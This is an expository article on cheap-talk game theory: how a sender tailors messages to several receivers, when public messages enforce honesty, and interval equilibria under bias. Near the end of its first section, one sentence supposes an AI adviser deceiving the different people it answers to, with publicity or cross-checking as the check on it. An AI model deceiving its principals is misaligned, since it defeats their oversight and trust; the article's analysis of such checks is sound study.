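# Tailored messages to several principals, and how making them public constrains the sender

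## Senders, receivers, and private and public messages

In economic theory, communication with multiple audiences is a problem in which an informed party talks to two or more people, who each act on what they hear. For example, a company director who knows how profitable the firm is may speak to lenders and a trade union, and a politician who knows which policies she would pursue may speak to conservative and liberal voters. Such speakers often want different listeners to believe different things, and they can often choose whether to address them separately or together. The subject belongs to game theory, the study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do.

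*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, a short paper by the economists Farrell and Gibbons (1989), is the usual starting point. It begins with everyday puzzles, such as whether a politician with conservative and liberal constituents should meet the two groups separately or together, and why people marry in public while letters of recommendation stay private. Publicity can make a speaker more or less credible, and the paper sorts the possibilities into five cases. For example, a firm speaking privately would like to claim high profits to a bond-rating agency and low profits to its union, so neither has much reason to believe it. If the firm addresses both at once, these incentives oppose each other, and it may become believable. But the writer of a recommendation letter may be less honest if the candidate is going to read it.

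### Talk that informs and talk that does not

In these models, the *sender* knows a fact, called the *state*, and sends messages about it. A *receiver* does not know the state, hears a message, and then takes an action that matters to both of them. A receiver is also a *principal* if the sender works for and reports to them.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses an example with one receiver to show how talk works. A company called Rayco is about to hire Sally for one of two jobs, one demanding and one undemanding. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco thinks the two are equally likely. If her ability is high, the demanding job is worth 2 to Sally and 1 to Rayco. If it is low, the undemanding job is worth 1 to Sally and 3 to Rayco. A mismatch is worth nothing to either. Sally can tell Rayco the truth, and Rayco can believe her, because misleading the company would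 put her in the wrong job.

This is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone, and the receiver draws correct conclusions from what the sender does. Specifically, it is a *separating equilibrium*, in which the message reveals the state and the sender has no reason to lie.

The same game has a second equilibrium, in which Rayco ignores everything Sally says. If she is equally likely to have high or low ability, the demanding job would bring the company 0.5 on average and the undemanding job 1.5, so Rayco always offers the undemanding one. Sally's words then change nothing, so she may as well say things unrelated to her ability, and Rayco is right to ignore them. Economists call this a *babbling* or *pooling equilibrium*, and it exists however well the two sides' interests agree, as long as talk is all they have. Farrell and Rabin think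 it absurd in Sally's case, because people who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Still, a proof that an honest equilibrium exists shows only that honesty could last, not that people will arrive at it.

In a version of the example that differs only in Sally's payoffs, the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability. It is worth 2 to her in either case, while the undemanding job is worth 0 if her ability is high and 1 if it is low. A low-ability Sally would therefore say the same thing as a high-ability Sally, so Rayco learns nothing and only babbling is possible. The sender's *bias* relative to a receiver is the gap, in a given state, between the action the sender wants and the action that receiver wants. A sender with several receivers can have a different bias toward each.

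### What the sender is able to say

Sally's second problem looks hopeless only because of an assumption about her messages. Theorists use three such assumptions, and their conclusions depend heavily on which one they choose.

The first is *cheap talk*, which Farrell and Gibbons define as talk that is not verifiable, not binding and not directly costly. A cheap message doesn't affect anyone's payoff by itself, but if a receiver believes it, they will act differently, and that action affects everybody.

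Under the second assumption the sender holds *verifiable evidence*, such as audited accounts or a driving record, which she can withhold but cannot fake. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, state the standard version exactly: the sender may name any set of possible states, provided that the true one is in it. She can be perfectly precise, or so vague as to include everything, but she cannot say anything false. Suppose that an able Sally has a certificate that a less able Sally could not obtain. The able Sally shows it and gets the demanding job. A candidate who shows nothing gives herself away, because an able one would have shown the certificate. Rayco learns the truth in both states, although nobody has forced Sally to speak. (The argument needs a sender who gains by proving her case. Ali and colleagues point to a buyer facing a monopolist: if she proves how much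 she values the good, the seller charges her that much, so she may prefer to stay vague.)

The third assumption is *commitment*, which means that the sender can fix in advance a rule linking states to messages and must keep to it whatever she then learns. The best-known example is in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants convictions, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, so the judge would acquit everyone if she heard nothing and convict 30 if she learned the full truth. The prosecutor chooses the investigation before he knows its result, and the law obliges him to report that result. He does best with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the result is "guilty", the judge faces even odds and is willing to convict. She therefore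 convicts 60 defendants, even though she knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

The same arithmetic works for Sally. Suppose that, before learning her own ability, she signs up for a test that passes every able candidate and one in three of the others, and that Rayco knows this. Of six typical candidates, three able and three not, four pass. Three of those four are able, which leaves Rayco just indifferent between the two jobs; following the convention that Kamenica and Gentzkow adopt, let an indifferent receiver do what the sender prefers. Sally's second problem then has three different answers:

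| What Sally can send | What Rayco learns | Chance that Sally gets the demanding job | Rayco's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Nothing | 0 | 1.5 |
| Verifiable evidence | Her ability | 1/2 | 2 |
| The result of a test she committed to | Either "probably able" (3 in 4) or "certainly not" | 2/3 | 1.5 |

Evidence helps Rayco, but commitment helps Sally and leaves Rayco no better off on average than if it had heard nothing. So more informative messages are not necessarily better for the receiver, at least when the sender designs the information.

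*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) fits all three assumptions into one framework by treating verifiability and commitment as separate features. With some probability, the message follows the rule that the sender announced; otherwise it follows one that she chose privately after learning the state. If that probability is zero, the game is cheap talk when she can misreport and disclosure of evidence when she can't. If it is one, the game is the prosecutor's. In between, more commitment should make messages more informative when the sender is free to misreport, and less informative when she can only conceal. The table shows the same pattern at its extremes, with commitment raising what Rayco learns from nothing to something in the first case and lowering it from everything to something in the second.

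### Who sees the message

When there is more than one receiver, it matters whether messages are private or public. A *private message* reaches only one receiver. A *public message* is a single message that all receivers see, and each knows that the others see it. If a manager sends the same words to ten employees in ten sealed letters, the messages are still private, because no employee can tell from her own letter whether the others received the same words.

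Public messages leave the sender with fewer options because she cannot tell different people different things. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, observe that this restriction can help her, because her listeners know she is not telling each of them a different lie. She can still choose the story everybody hears, so the restriction is much weaker than the prosecutor's commitment. Goltsman and Pavlov also study senders who combine the two channels by making an announcement to everyone and giving further details in private.

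In the remaining arrangement, *cross-checking*, the sender writes to each receiver privately and the receivers can compare their messages afterwards. This opportunity does not guarantee the same effect as making the messages public. Goltsman and Pavlov note that receivers who are allowed to talk can always treat what they tell one another as uninformative, in which case every equilibrium of the private game survives.

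In most of these models, the channel is fixed before the sender learns anything. Real speakers often choose the channel, and their choice may reveal information. Farrell and Gibbons leave open what a listener should infer when a speaker tells her privately something he could have said publicly.

### Tailoring, contradiction and deception

*Tailoring* means sending different messages to different receivers about the same state. Much of it is innocent. A finance director may give lenders the cash flow month by month and tell the staff only that the year was profitable. In one of Goltsman and Pavlov's examples, the sender need not say anything false to either receiver. She shares one receiver's interests and tells him everything, but her bias relative to the other is so large that he would believe nothing she told him.

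Two messages contradict each other when they cannot both be true, as when a boss tells each of two candidates that she will get the only available promotion. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines a message's accepted meaning as a set of states, and the message is a lie if the true state lies outside that set. If two messages have no state in common, at least one is a lie, and anyone who sees both can tell this without knowing the true state. A sender can also lie without contradicting himself, for example if the boss tells both candidates that the first will be promoted when he has already chosen the second.

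Sobel calls a message deceptive if some other message would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. More exactly, the beliefs that follow the deceptive message are a mixture of those the other message would have produced and beliefs that rule out the truth. Lying is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for deception. Inflated letters of recommendation are lies, but they deceive nobody if every reader discounts them. A true but partial statement deceives if a fuller one was available and the receiver would have believed it. A receiver who ignores the sender cannot be deceived. Deception does not always do harm; Sobel mentions the doctor who spares a patient the details of a terminal diagnosis.

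These distinctions determine how much information someone studying actual advisers needs. An observer can establish tailoring, and sometimes contradiction, from copies of the messages alone. To identify which message is the lie, the observer must also know what the sender believed about the state. To establish deception, the observer needs some idea of how the receivers interpreted the messages.

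### Common agency

Economists have a separate theory of agents with several principals, in which the agent hides his actions rather than his knowledge. In Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency* (1986), several principals each offer one agent a schedule of rewards, at the same time and without coordinating. The agent looks at the total on offer and chooses an action that the principals cannot observe, though they do see its outcome. Sometimes the principals have chosen to share the agent, as when several manufacturers sell through one broker. Sometimes the position itself comes with several principals, as when a firm pays tax to both state and federal governments or a brand manager answers to the heads of marketing and finance. In either case, the principals compete for influence by paying the agent. In the problem of multiple audiences, the sender has private knowledge, and the receivers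 cannot pay her and can only decide how far to believe her. Farrell and Gibbons exclude such payments by assumption. A real brand manager probably faces both problems at once, since the two superiors who help set her pay also read her reports.

### Kinds of evidence

Theorists can state the exact conditions under which an honest equilibrium exists, but they do so by assuming that the sender lies whenever lying benefits him. Farrell and Gibbons set aside the wish to protect a reputation, and Farrell and Rabin concede that real people seem to lie less than the theory implies they should. Battaglini and Makarov (2010) explain in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* that they used a laboratory to test whether people behave as the models predict because a test requires observing the sender's private information, the message and the receivers' actions, and researchers can rarely observe all three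 elsewhere. In the laboratory, the experimenter assigns the payoffs and so knows who has a reason to lie, although the sums at stake are small.

Companies, central banks and diplomats communicate with real stakes, but researchers who study their records have to infer what the speaker knew and wanted, and other things usually change when communication moves from private to public. Tests of AI systems show how a system behaves under prompts that the experimenters wrote. They bear on a newer form of the question, which is whether publicity or cross-checking makes it harder for an AI adviser to deceive the different people it answers to.

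## The two-state model: when a public message is more credible than private ones

Farrell and Gibbons model the problem with two possible states, two receivers, and two actions for each receiver. They use algebra, but an invented numerical example is easier to follow. An adviser has inspected a plant and knows whether it needs repair (state 1) or is sound (state 2). A finance director must decide whether to release money for repairs, and a safety officer must decide whether to close the plant. Each would act if she knew the plant needed repair, but not if she knew it was sound.

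The adviser works at the plant. In either state, he wants the money and does not want a closure. He can say anything, and neither receiver can check it.

### The adviser's payoffs

In a given state, the adviser's temptation to lie depends only on how much he prefers one of a receiver's actions to the other. Farrell and Gibbons therefore set his payoff from a receiver to zero when she takes the wrong action for the state. When she takes the right one, his payoff in states 1 and 2 is v₁ and v₂ for one receiver (here the director), and w₁ and w₂ for the other (here the officer). A negative value means that the adviser would prefer that receiver to take the wrong action.

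| | Plant needs repair (state 1) | Plant is sound (state 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Director acts correctly | She releases the money: v₁ = 5 | She withholds it: v₂ = −2 |
| Officer acts correctly | She closes the plant: w₁ = −2 | She leaves it open: w₂ = 5 |
| Both act correctly | 3 | 3 |

The adviser's total payoff is the sum of what he gets from each receiver. If the plant is sound and the director wrongly releases the money while the officer rightly leaves the plant open, the adviser gets 0 + 5 = 5.

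### When the adviser would tell the truth

An honest equilibrium exists exactly when the adviser would not want to mislead receivers who believe him.

In a private conversation with the director, if the plant needs repair, the adviser gets 5 from telling the truth and 0 from lying. If the plant is sound, he gets −2 from telling the truth and 0 from claiming that it needs repair. He would therefore lie about a sound plant, and the director, who can work this out, has no reason to believe him. In general, the adviser will be honest with the director in private only if v₁ and v₂ are both at least zero. He will be honest with the officer in private only if w₁ and w₂ are both at least zero. That condition fails because w₁ is −2, so if the plant needed repair, he would tell her that it was sound.

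The sender can't credibly tell either receiver part of the truth in private, because he wants each of them to take the same action in both states. Only babbling is possible, as it was when Sally wanted the demanding job whatever her ability.

Now suppose the adviser speaks to the director and the officer at once. If the plant is sound and he says so, he loses 2 with the director but gains 5 with the officer, for a total of 3. If he says instead that it needs repair, he gets the money, but the officer closes the plant and the adviser's total is zero. If the plant does need repair, he again gets 3 by telling the truth and zero by lying. So he tells the truth in both states, and the receivers can believe him. The conditions for honesty in public are that v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ are both at least zero.

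The adviser no longer gains from the lie that would have worked on the director, because the officer would believe it too. This holds even though nobody has caught him in a contradiction or threatened to punish him.

Farrell and Gibbons's first proposition, which follows from the three pairs of conditions, is that a sender who can be honest with each receiver in private can also be honest with both in public. This holds because if v₁, v₂, w₁ and w₂ are all at least zero, so are the sums v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂. The converse is false, since in the plant example both sums are 3 although v₂ and w₁ are negative.

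### Lies that pull in opposite directions

The same conditions imply that when honesty fails in both private channels, a public message can make it possible only if the sender wants to tell the two receivers opposite lies. Suppose that v₂ is negative, as it is for the adviser. If honesty works in public, w₂ must be positive to make up for it. Because w₂ is positive, the private channel to the officer must fail in state 1, so w₁ is negative and v₁ must be positive to make up for that. Whatever the plant's true condition, the adviser therefore wants the director to believe that it needs repair and the officer to believe that it is sound.

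Suppose the officer can order extra maintenance staff instead of closing the plant, and the adviser wants the extra staff in either state. His payoffs with her become w = (4, −3), while those with the director remain v = (5, −2). Both private channels still fail, but the adviser now wants to tell both women the same lie, that the plant needs repair. When the plant is sound, telling the truth publicly lowers his payoff by 2 with the director and 3 with the officer, so he gains 5 by announcing that it needs repair, more than he would from either private lie. Publicity stops a sender from telling different people different things, but it does not restrain a lie he would tell everyone.

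Even opposite lies may fail to cancel out, because each temptation to lie has to be outweighed in the state where it arises. Suppose that, in the example of the officer who can close the plant, the adviser gains only 1 from necessary repair money instead of 5. If the plant needs repair, the truth now brings him 1 from the director and costs him 2 with the officer, so he would announce that the plant is sound.

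The receivers also have to know this. The director can trust the public announcement only if she knows roughly what the adviser has at stake with the officer, as well as what he wants from her. Farrell and Gibbons assume that everyone knows all the payoffs, which is a strong assumption for a finance director who has never had to think about plant closures.

### Five cases

Farrell and Gibbons distinguish five cases by where an honest equilibrium exists. The adviser's payoffs with the director can stay at (5, −2) in four of them.

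| Case | Director (v₁, v₂) | Officer (w₁, w₂) | Sums | Honest in private with | Honest in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | (5, 2) | (1, 4) | (6, 6) | Both | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | (5, −2) | (1, 4) | (6, 2) | The officer only | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | (5, −2) | (−2, 5) | (3, 3) | Neither | Yes |
| Subversion | (5, −2) | (1, 1) | (6, −1) | The officer only | No |
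| No communication | (5, −2) | (4, −3) | (9, −5) | Neither | No |

One-sided discipline and subversion differ here only in how much the adviser loses by misleading the officer. In both, he wants her to make the right decision, so he can be honest with her in private. He would gain 2 by telling the director that a sound plant needs repair, but saying so in public would also mislead the officer. If he loses 4 by misleading her, he tells the truth to both. If the loss is only 1, he lies to both, and the officer can no longer trust him as she could in private.

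With the director's numbers fixed at (5, −2), the adviser will be honest in public only if w₁ is at least −5 and w₂ is at least 2. So when the plant is sound, he must not only agree with the officer but also care about her decision at least as much as he cares about the director's money.

Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that talks to its investors and to a rival considering whether to enter its market. The firm would always tell the rival to stay out, so the rival has no reason to believe it in private, but they assume that the firm can speak credibly to investors. If the firm cares more about its investors, its public statements are honest and the rival can learn from them. If it cares more about keeping the rival out, investors can't learn from its public statements either. They suggest that summit meetings may have the same problem, because heads of state who have some reason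 to be honest with each other in private might only posture if the public could hear every word.

Battaglini and Makarov, who tested the five cases in a laboratory, describe the public game as the sum of the two private ones, with the sender required to use one message for both. The same addition works for larger audiences. McLean's master's thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (2008), extends the model and gives the example of a politician who knows whether he will raise social spending (state 1) or cut it (state 2). Most voters want more spending, so he would always promise them more, but he has some reason to be honest with foreign investors and the European Union.

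| Audience | He will raise spending | He will cut spending |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 10 | −10 |
| Investors | 1 | 6 |
| European Union | 1 | 6 |
| Voters and investors | 11 | −4 |
| Voters and European Union | 11 | −4 |
| All three | 12 | 2 |

If only the investors or only the European Union were listening along with the voters, the sender would still gain 4 by hiding a planned cut. If all three were listening, he would lose 2 by hiding it. A larger audience therefore helps if the added listeners give him reasons to tell the truth, but makes matters worse if he wants to deceive them all in the same way.

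### Who gains from honesty

The existence of an honest equilibrium does not mean that the sender wants to play it. Receivers always prefer it to babbling, since each cares only about matching her own action to the state and better information can only help her do that. (Farrell and Gibbons note an exception outside the model: a receiver might prefer ignorance if other people would react to the fact that she had been informed.)

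The sender's preference depends on what the receivers would do if they learned nothing. If π is the probability that the plant needs repair, the director releases the money by default when π times her gain from releasing it if the plant needs repair exceeds (1 − π) times her gain from withholding it if the plant is sound. A similar rule determines the officer's default. Two people with the same beliefs can have different defaults because the mistake that would hurt one more may not be the one that would hurt the other more.

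With only one receiver, the sender never prefers babbling in this model. In an honest equilibrium, he can bring about either of her actions by choosing what to say, including the one she would have taken by default, so he cannot be worse off. The argument also covers a public message to two receivers who share a default, for example if both would act as though the plant needed repair.

It can fail when their defaults differ, because no public statement that they believe will make one of them act as though the plant needed repair and the other as though it were sound. The adviser in the mutual-discipline case gets 3 from honesty in either state, and compares this with what he would get by saying nothing:

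| What the receivers do by default | Adviser's payoff if the plant needs repair | Adviser's payoff if the plant is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Release money, leave plant open | 5 | 5 |
| Release money, close plant | 3 | 0 |
| Withhold money, leave plant open | 0 | 3 |
| Withhold money, close plant | −2 | −2 |

In the top row, the adviser already gets everything he wants when the receivers are uncertain, and an honest announcement would lower his payoff by 2 in either state. The receivers are worse off when he stays silent. Suppose the two states are equally likely. The director gains 3 from releasing money that the plant needs and 1 from withholding money that it doesn't. The officer gains 1 from a necessary closure and 3 from leaving a sound plant open. These payoffs produce the defaults in the top row. Each receiver gets 1.5 on average without information and would get 2 with it.

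Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. Each employee would leave if she knew she would not get it, but would stay if her chances were about even. The boss wants both to stay. If he announces the truth in public, one of them will leave, so he prefers to reveal nothing. They make the same point about a government that has decided which of two neighbourhoods a new highway will run through and wants the residents of both to keep investing in the meantime.

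This preference for silence is strongest under mutual discipline, where the sender may prefer it in both states. Under full communication he always prefers honesty. Under one-sided discipline he may prefer silence on average, but not in both states. An example is the adviser with v = (5, −2) and w = (1, 4), whose receivers release the money and leave the plant open by default. If the plant needs repair, honesty brings him 6 and silence 5. If it is sound, honesty brings him 2 and silence 4. If the two states are equally likely, silence brings him 4.5 on average and honesty 4.

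These results bear on whether people will reach the honest equilibrium, since babbling is always an equilibrium too. When the receivers share a default, Farrell and Gibbons expect them and the sender to reach the honest one. If the receivers had stopped paying attention, the sender could point out that he would gain from convincing them only if his claim were true, and they could confirm this from his payoffs. All three parties also prefer the honest equilibrium, so none of them would try to stop him from speaking. The boss with two candidates, by contrast, would not want to make this argument.

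The same reasoning affects the choice of channel. Under mutual discipline with a shared default, everybody would be content with a public meeting. With different defaults, Farrell and Gibbons expect that the sender might refuse to speak in public but still be willing to talk in private, where his messages convey no information. McLean describes an entrepreneur whose business partners assume that his firm is doing well and whose aunt assumes that it is failing. Unless they hear otherwise, the partners will invest and the aunt will send him money. A credible public statement could lose him one of these sources of money. He may also prefer private conversations to public silence, because nobody expects to learn anything from the conversations and so nobody can blame him for withholding information.

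Mutual discipline therefore gives the weakest guarantee where publicity looks most useful. The public channel would make the sender honest, but he may be the one who decides whether to use it.

### What the model leaves out

Reputation and payments, both of which Farrell and Gibbons set aside, could make publicity unnecessary. If every lie carried a penalty of at least 2 for the adviser in the mutual-discipline case, in fines or lost trust, he could be honest with the director and the officer separately. But a penalty that deters private lies may not deter a public one. When he wants to tell both receivers that a sound plant needs repair, a fine of 3 deters either private lie, but he gains 5 from a single public lie, so the fine would have to grow with the number of people he misled.

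Messages in the model also have no direct effect on the sender's payoff, which excludes some familiar cases of two audiences. In the inflationary 1970s, many American firms were reluctant to adopt an accounting method that would have lowered their reported profits and therefore their taxes, possibly because investors saw the same figures. But a tax bill depends on the reported profit itself, whatever the tax authority believes, so this is not cheap talk. *Lobbying with two audiences* shows that when senders can prove what they say, mutual discipline disappears, and full honesty can be possible in private but not in public.

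Finally, the receivers act independently. Neither the director nor the officer cares what the other does, and the adviser's payoff from one doesn't depend on the other's decision. This would not hold if they sat on a committee that voted on a single repair plan. Du, Li and Xu (2026), in *Going Public*, study a person who proposes a project that needs a certain number of votes. Once she proposes it, she wants every member to accept. She would privately send each of them the most persuasive message, so her private messages convey nothing beyond the proposal itself. Public messages let her reach any outcome that private ones do. In the version of the model where payoffs are linear in the state, public messages can be strictly better for her only if two members each share some of her interests but conflict with each other. Farrell and Gibbons, whose receivers decide separately, find no such general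 advantage for public messages.

### More than two states

With two states, a sender who does not randomize his messages reveals either the state or nothing. With three, he can also reveal one state and leave the other two indistinguishable. Farrell and Gibbons point out that this makes their categories less clear-cut, since a public message may then be less informative than one private message and more informative than the other.

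McLean also finds what she calls mutual subversion, in which a sender can tell each receiver something true in private but can tell them nothing in public. In her example, an organiser seeks money from two sponsors for a project he has already chosen. One sponsor favours Project One, accepts Project Two and would obstruct Project Three. The other favours Three, accepts Two and would obstruct One. McLean specifies only which payoffs are positive and which are negative, and the following numbers fit her description. As before, the organiser gets zero from a sponsor who responds wrongly, for example by supporting a project he is not running.

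| Organiser's payoff when | Project One | Project Two | Project Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor who favours One responds correctly | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| The sponsor who favours Three responds correctly | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| Both respond correctly | −2 | 4 | −2 |

In private, the organiser tells the sponsor who favours One whether his project is One, but nothing more. Suppose that she prepares to support Two when he says it isn't One. If the project is One, he gets 1 by saying so and nothing by denying it. If it is Two, he gets 2 by telling the truth and nothing by claiming it is One. If it is Three, he gets nothing either way. He therefore has no reason to lie. He treats the sponsor who favours Three the same way, with One and Three swapped.

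In public he cannot reveal that the project is One or Three, because either announcement would cost him 2, and he could avoid the loss by being vague. He might still try to announce Project Two when it is true and otherwise admit only that it is not Two. Each sponsor would then have to prepare for either her favourite project or the one she opposes. If both hoped for the best, the arrangement would be stable. But if either of them prepared for the worst, the organiser would sometimes do better by falsely announcing Two, and the sponsors would have to ignore him. (At equal odds, both prepare for the worst if correct responses to Projects One, Two and Three are worth 1, 3 and 2 to the sponsor who favours One, and 2, 3 and 1 to the sponsor who favours Three.)

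This is consistent with Farrell and Gibbons's first proposition. If the organiser could tell each sponsor the whole truth in private, he could also do so in public, because the payoffs add up in the same way for any number of states. The only honesty that publicity prevents here is partial, but two people with different interests may be unable to communicate more honestly than that.

McLean also uses the three-state model to ask what listeners can learn from the sender's choice of channel. With two states, the sender gains nothing by waiting to learn the state before choosing a channel, since using a different channel in each state would reveal the state. With three states, he may gain by waiting. Her example is again a firm that faces a possible rival and also needs credit. Suppose the firm may be strong, middling or weak, and the rival's correct responses are worth 3, −1 and −3 to the firm,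 respectively, while the lenders' are worth 2 in every state. Without information, both audiences respond as they would to a middling firm.

| Channel | Strong firm gets | Middling firm gets | Weak firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always private | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Always public | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Public only if strong | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The firm can tell its lenders the truth in private, but cannot convince the rival that it is strong. It can credibly reveal its strength by speaking publicly, but then a weak firm can no longer be honest with its lenders. The firm avoids both problems by speaking publicly only when it is strong. The rival learns that the firm is strong from its decision to speak publicly, whatever the firm then says. If the firm asks to speak privately, the rival can infer that it is not strong, but cannot tell whether it is middling or weak.

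## Degrees of bias: a model in which the sender can be vague

In the two-state model, the adviser reveals either the plant's condition or nothing. In practice, a plant can be more or less worn, and an adviser can be more or less precise about it. When the state can take any value in a range, the adviser can reveal part of what he knows, and the size of his bias determines how much he reveals.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, solved this problem for one receiver. In the version that most later work uses, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. Here the state is the plant's wear, from 0 (as new) to 1 (worn out). The adviser knows it, and the finance director sets a repair budget, also on a scale from 0 to 1. She wants the budget to equal the wear, and her loss is the square of the distance between them. The adviser wants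 the budget to exceed the wear by a fixed amount b, his bias, and his loss is the square of the distance from that higher figure. Both want a larger budget when the plant is more worn, and both know b.

### Why the sender reports only an interval

The adviser cannot credibly report the exact wear. If the director believed every figure, the adviser would add b to the true one and get exactly the budget he wanted. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model gives a familiar example, in which an adviser who always favours lower interest rates says that inflation is not a problem instead of mentioning his preference.

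He can still honestly report a range for the wear. Suppose his messages can lead the director to one of several budgets. He prefers whichever is closest to the wear plus b. The budget he wants rises with the wear, so the levels of wear at which he chooses a given budget form an interval. In effect, she learns from his message which interval the wear lies in, and she sets the budget at the interval's midpoint.

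Neighbouring budgets must be more than 2b apart. Between any two of them there is a cutoff, the level of wear at which he is indifferent between them. The budget he wants at the cutoff, which is the cutoff plus b, must lie halfway between the two. The lower budget is the midpoint of an interval that ends at the cutoff, so it lies below the cutoff and more than b below the halfway point. The gap between the two budgets is twice that distance. Only a limited number of budgets therefore fit between 0 and 1, however small the bias.

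The same condition gives the lengths of the intervals. Let t be a cutoff, s the one below it and u the one above. The two budgets are (s + t)/2 and (t + u)/2, so indifference at t requires

t + b = ½ [(s + t)/2 + (t + u)/2],

which rearranges to (u − t) − (t − s) = 4b. Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so the adviser is vaguest about badly worn plants. This vagueness keeps him honest. The top message covers such a wide range that the director responds with a large budget, too large even for him if the wear is below the cutoff.

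If there are N intervals and the shortest has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2bN(N − 1), and this sum must be 1. Since L has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest possible number is

N = −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

The adviser can use two intervals only if the bias is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12, and four only if it is below 1/24. With a bias of 1/4 or more, the adviser can convey nothing.

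For b = 0.1, the formula gives 1.79, which rounds up to two intervals. Their lengths must differ by 0.4 and add up to 1, so they are 0.3 and 0.7. The director sets a budget of 0.15 if she hears that the wear is below 0.3, and 0.65 if she hears that it is above. An adviser who finds a wear of exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two. (Equilibria with fewer intervals also exist, including babbling. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that these interval equilibria exist, and supplied a correct one; the theorem itself stands.)

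The director's average loss is 1/12 if she learns nothing. To make cases easier to compare, count this as 100 and perfect information as 0. Her loss with N intervals is then 100/N² + 400b²(N² − 1), which is 37 for a bias of 0.1 and two intervals. Her budget is correct on average, so on the original scale the adviser's average loss is hers plus b², a constant that no message can remove. Both of them therefore prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals before he inspects the plant. After the inspection, he may prefer a less informative one. For example, if he finds a wear of 0.35, he wants a budget of 0.45. Babbling would bring him 0.5, but the honest message brings him 0.65.

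### Two receivers and the average bias

Goltsman and Pavlov add a second receiver. Suppose the safety officer decides how far to cut the plant's running hours, again on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants the cut to equal the wear. The adviser has a bias of b₁ toward the officer and b₂ toward the director, and his loss is the sum of his losses from their two decisions. A negative b₁ means that he wants a smaller cut than she does. (Goltsman and Pavlov attach the biases to the receivers instead of the sender. This only relabels the actions, but it puts their intervals in the opposite order.)

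The receivers' decisions are independent, as in the two-state model, so private messages split the problem into two games. The adviser tells each receiver exactly as much as he would if she were the only one, and the interval formula applies to b₁ and b₂ separately.

After a public message, both receivers hold the same beliefs about the wear and choose the same number, a. If the wear is θ, the adviser's total loss is

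(a − θ − b₁)² + (a − θ − b₂)² = 2(a − θ − b̄)² + ½(b₁ − b₂)²,

where b̄ is the average of b₁ and b₂. The last term does not depend on a, so nothing he says can change it. What remains is twice the loss of a sender who faces one receiver with bias b̄. A public message is therefore as informative as a message to a single receiver with the average bias.

If he puts a weight of λ on the officer's decision and 1 − λ on the director's, the same expansion gives a bias of λb₁ + (1 − λ)b₂. Goltsman and Pavlov note in an earlier version of their paper that the weighted average also works for more than two receivers. The result requires squared losses if the weights are unequal, but with equal weights it also holds for other losses that rise ever faster with distance, as long as the adviser has the same kind of loss from both decisions.

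Suppose his biases are −1/2 and 1/2. Either bias alone would rule out any honesty in private, but their average is zero. If he tells the truth in public, he loses 1/4 from each decision. If he shifts his report by Δ, his total loss becomes (Δ + ½)² + (Δ − ½)² = ½ + 2Δ², so any lie makes him worse off. He can therefore reveal the wear exactly, as he could with biases of −5 and 5.

Complete honesty requires the biases to cancel exactly, because the adviser can now tell small lies as well as large ones. But biases that nearly cancel are almost as good. Biases of −0.5 and 0.52 average 0.01, which allows seven intervals and leaves each receiver with a loss of only 4. Unequal weights can do more harm. If the adviser with biases of −1/2 and 1/2 cares three times as much about the budget as about the running hours, his weighted average bias is 1/4 and his public messages convey no information.

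### Which channel the sender prefers, and what the receivers get

Goltsman and Pavlov rank the channels by the sender's average payoff before he learns the state, assuming the players reach the most informative equilibrium in each. The receivers' losses follow from the interval formula.

| Bias toward officer and director | Losses in private (officer, director) | Loss of each in public | Adviser prefers |
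|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.5 | 0, 100 | 100 | Private |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 100, 100 | 0 | Public |
| 0 and 0.4 | 0, 100 | 73 | Private |
| 0 and 0.26 | 0, 100 | 45 | Public |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 37, 73 | 52 | Public |

The top row shows subversion. The adviser would tell the officer everything in private, but the average bias of 1/4 is just large enough to silence him in public. The officer loses everything she would have learned, and the director gains nothing. The second row shows mutual discipline, where both receivers would learn nothing in private but learn everything in public.

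One-sided discipline occurs when the adviser has no bias toward the officer and a bias b₂ between 1/4 and 1/2 toward the director. In private, the officer learns everything and the director nothing. In public, the average bias lies between 1/8 and 1/4, so both learn which of two intervals the wear is in, with the cutoff at ½ − b₂. If b₂ is 0.4, the cutoff is 0.1, and the adviser will usually say only that the wear is above it. If b₂ is 0.26, the cutoff is 0.24 and the message is more informative. The adviser is indifferent between the two channels when b₂ is about 0.289 and prefers to speak in private when it is higher.

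As with one receiver, the adviser's average loss is the sum of the receivers' losses plus a constant, here b₁² + b₂². He therefore prefers the channel that minimises the receivers' combined loss. (If he weights the two decisions unequally, he minimises a sum with the same weights.) That channel can still be worse for one of them. When b₂ is 0.26, he prefers to speak in public, which lowers the director's loss from 100 to 45 but raises the officer's from 0 to 45, so she would prefer that he advise her privately.

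Each receiver can tell whether publicity helps her by comparing the adviser's bias toward her, which she faces in private, with the average of his two biases, which she faces in public. In absolute value, the average never exceeds the larger bias, so publicity never hurts the receiver toward whom he is more biased, though it can hurt the other.

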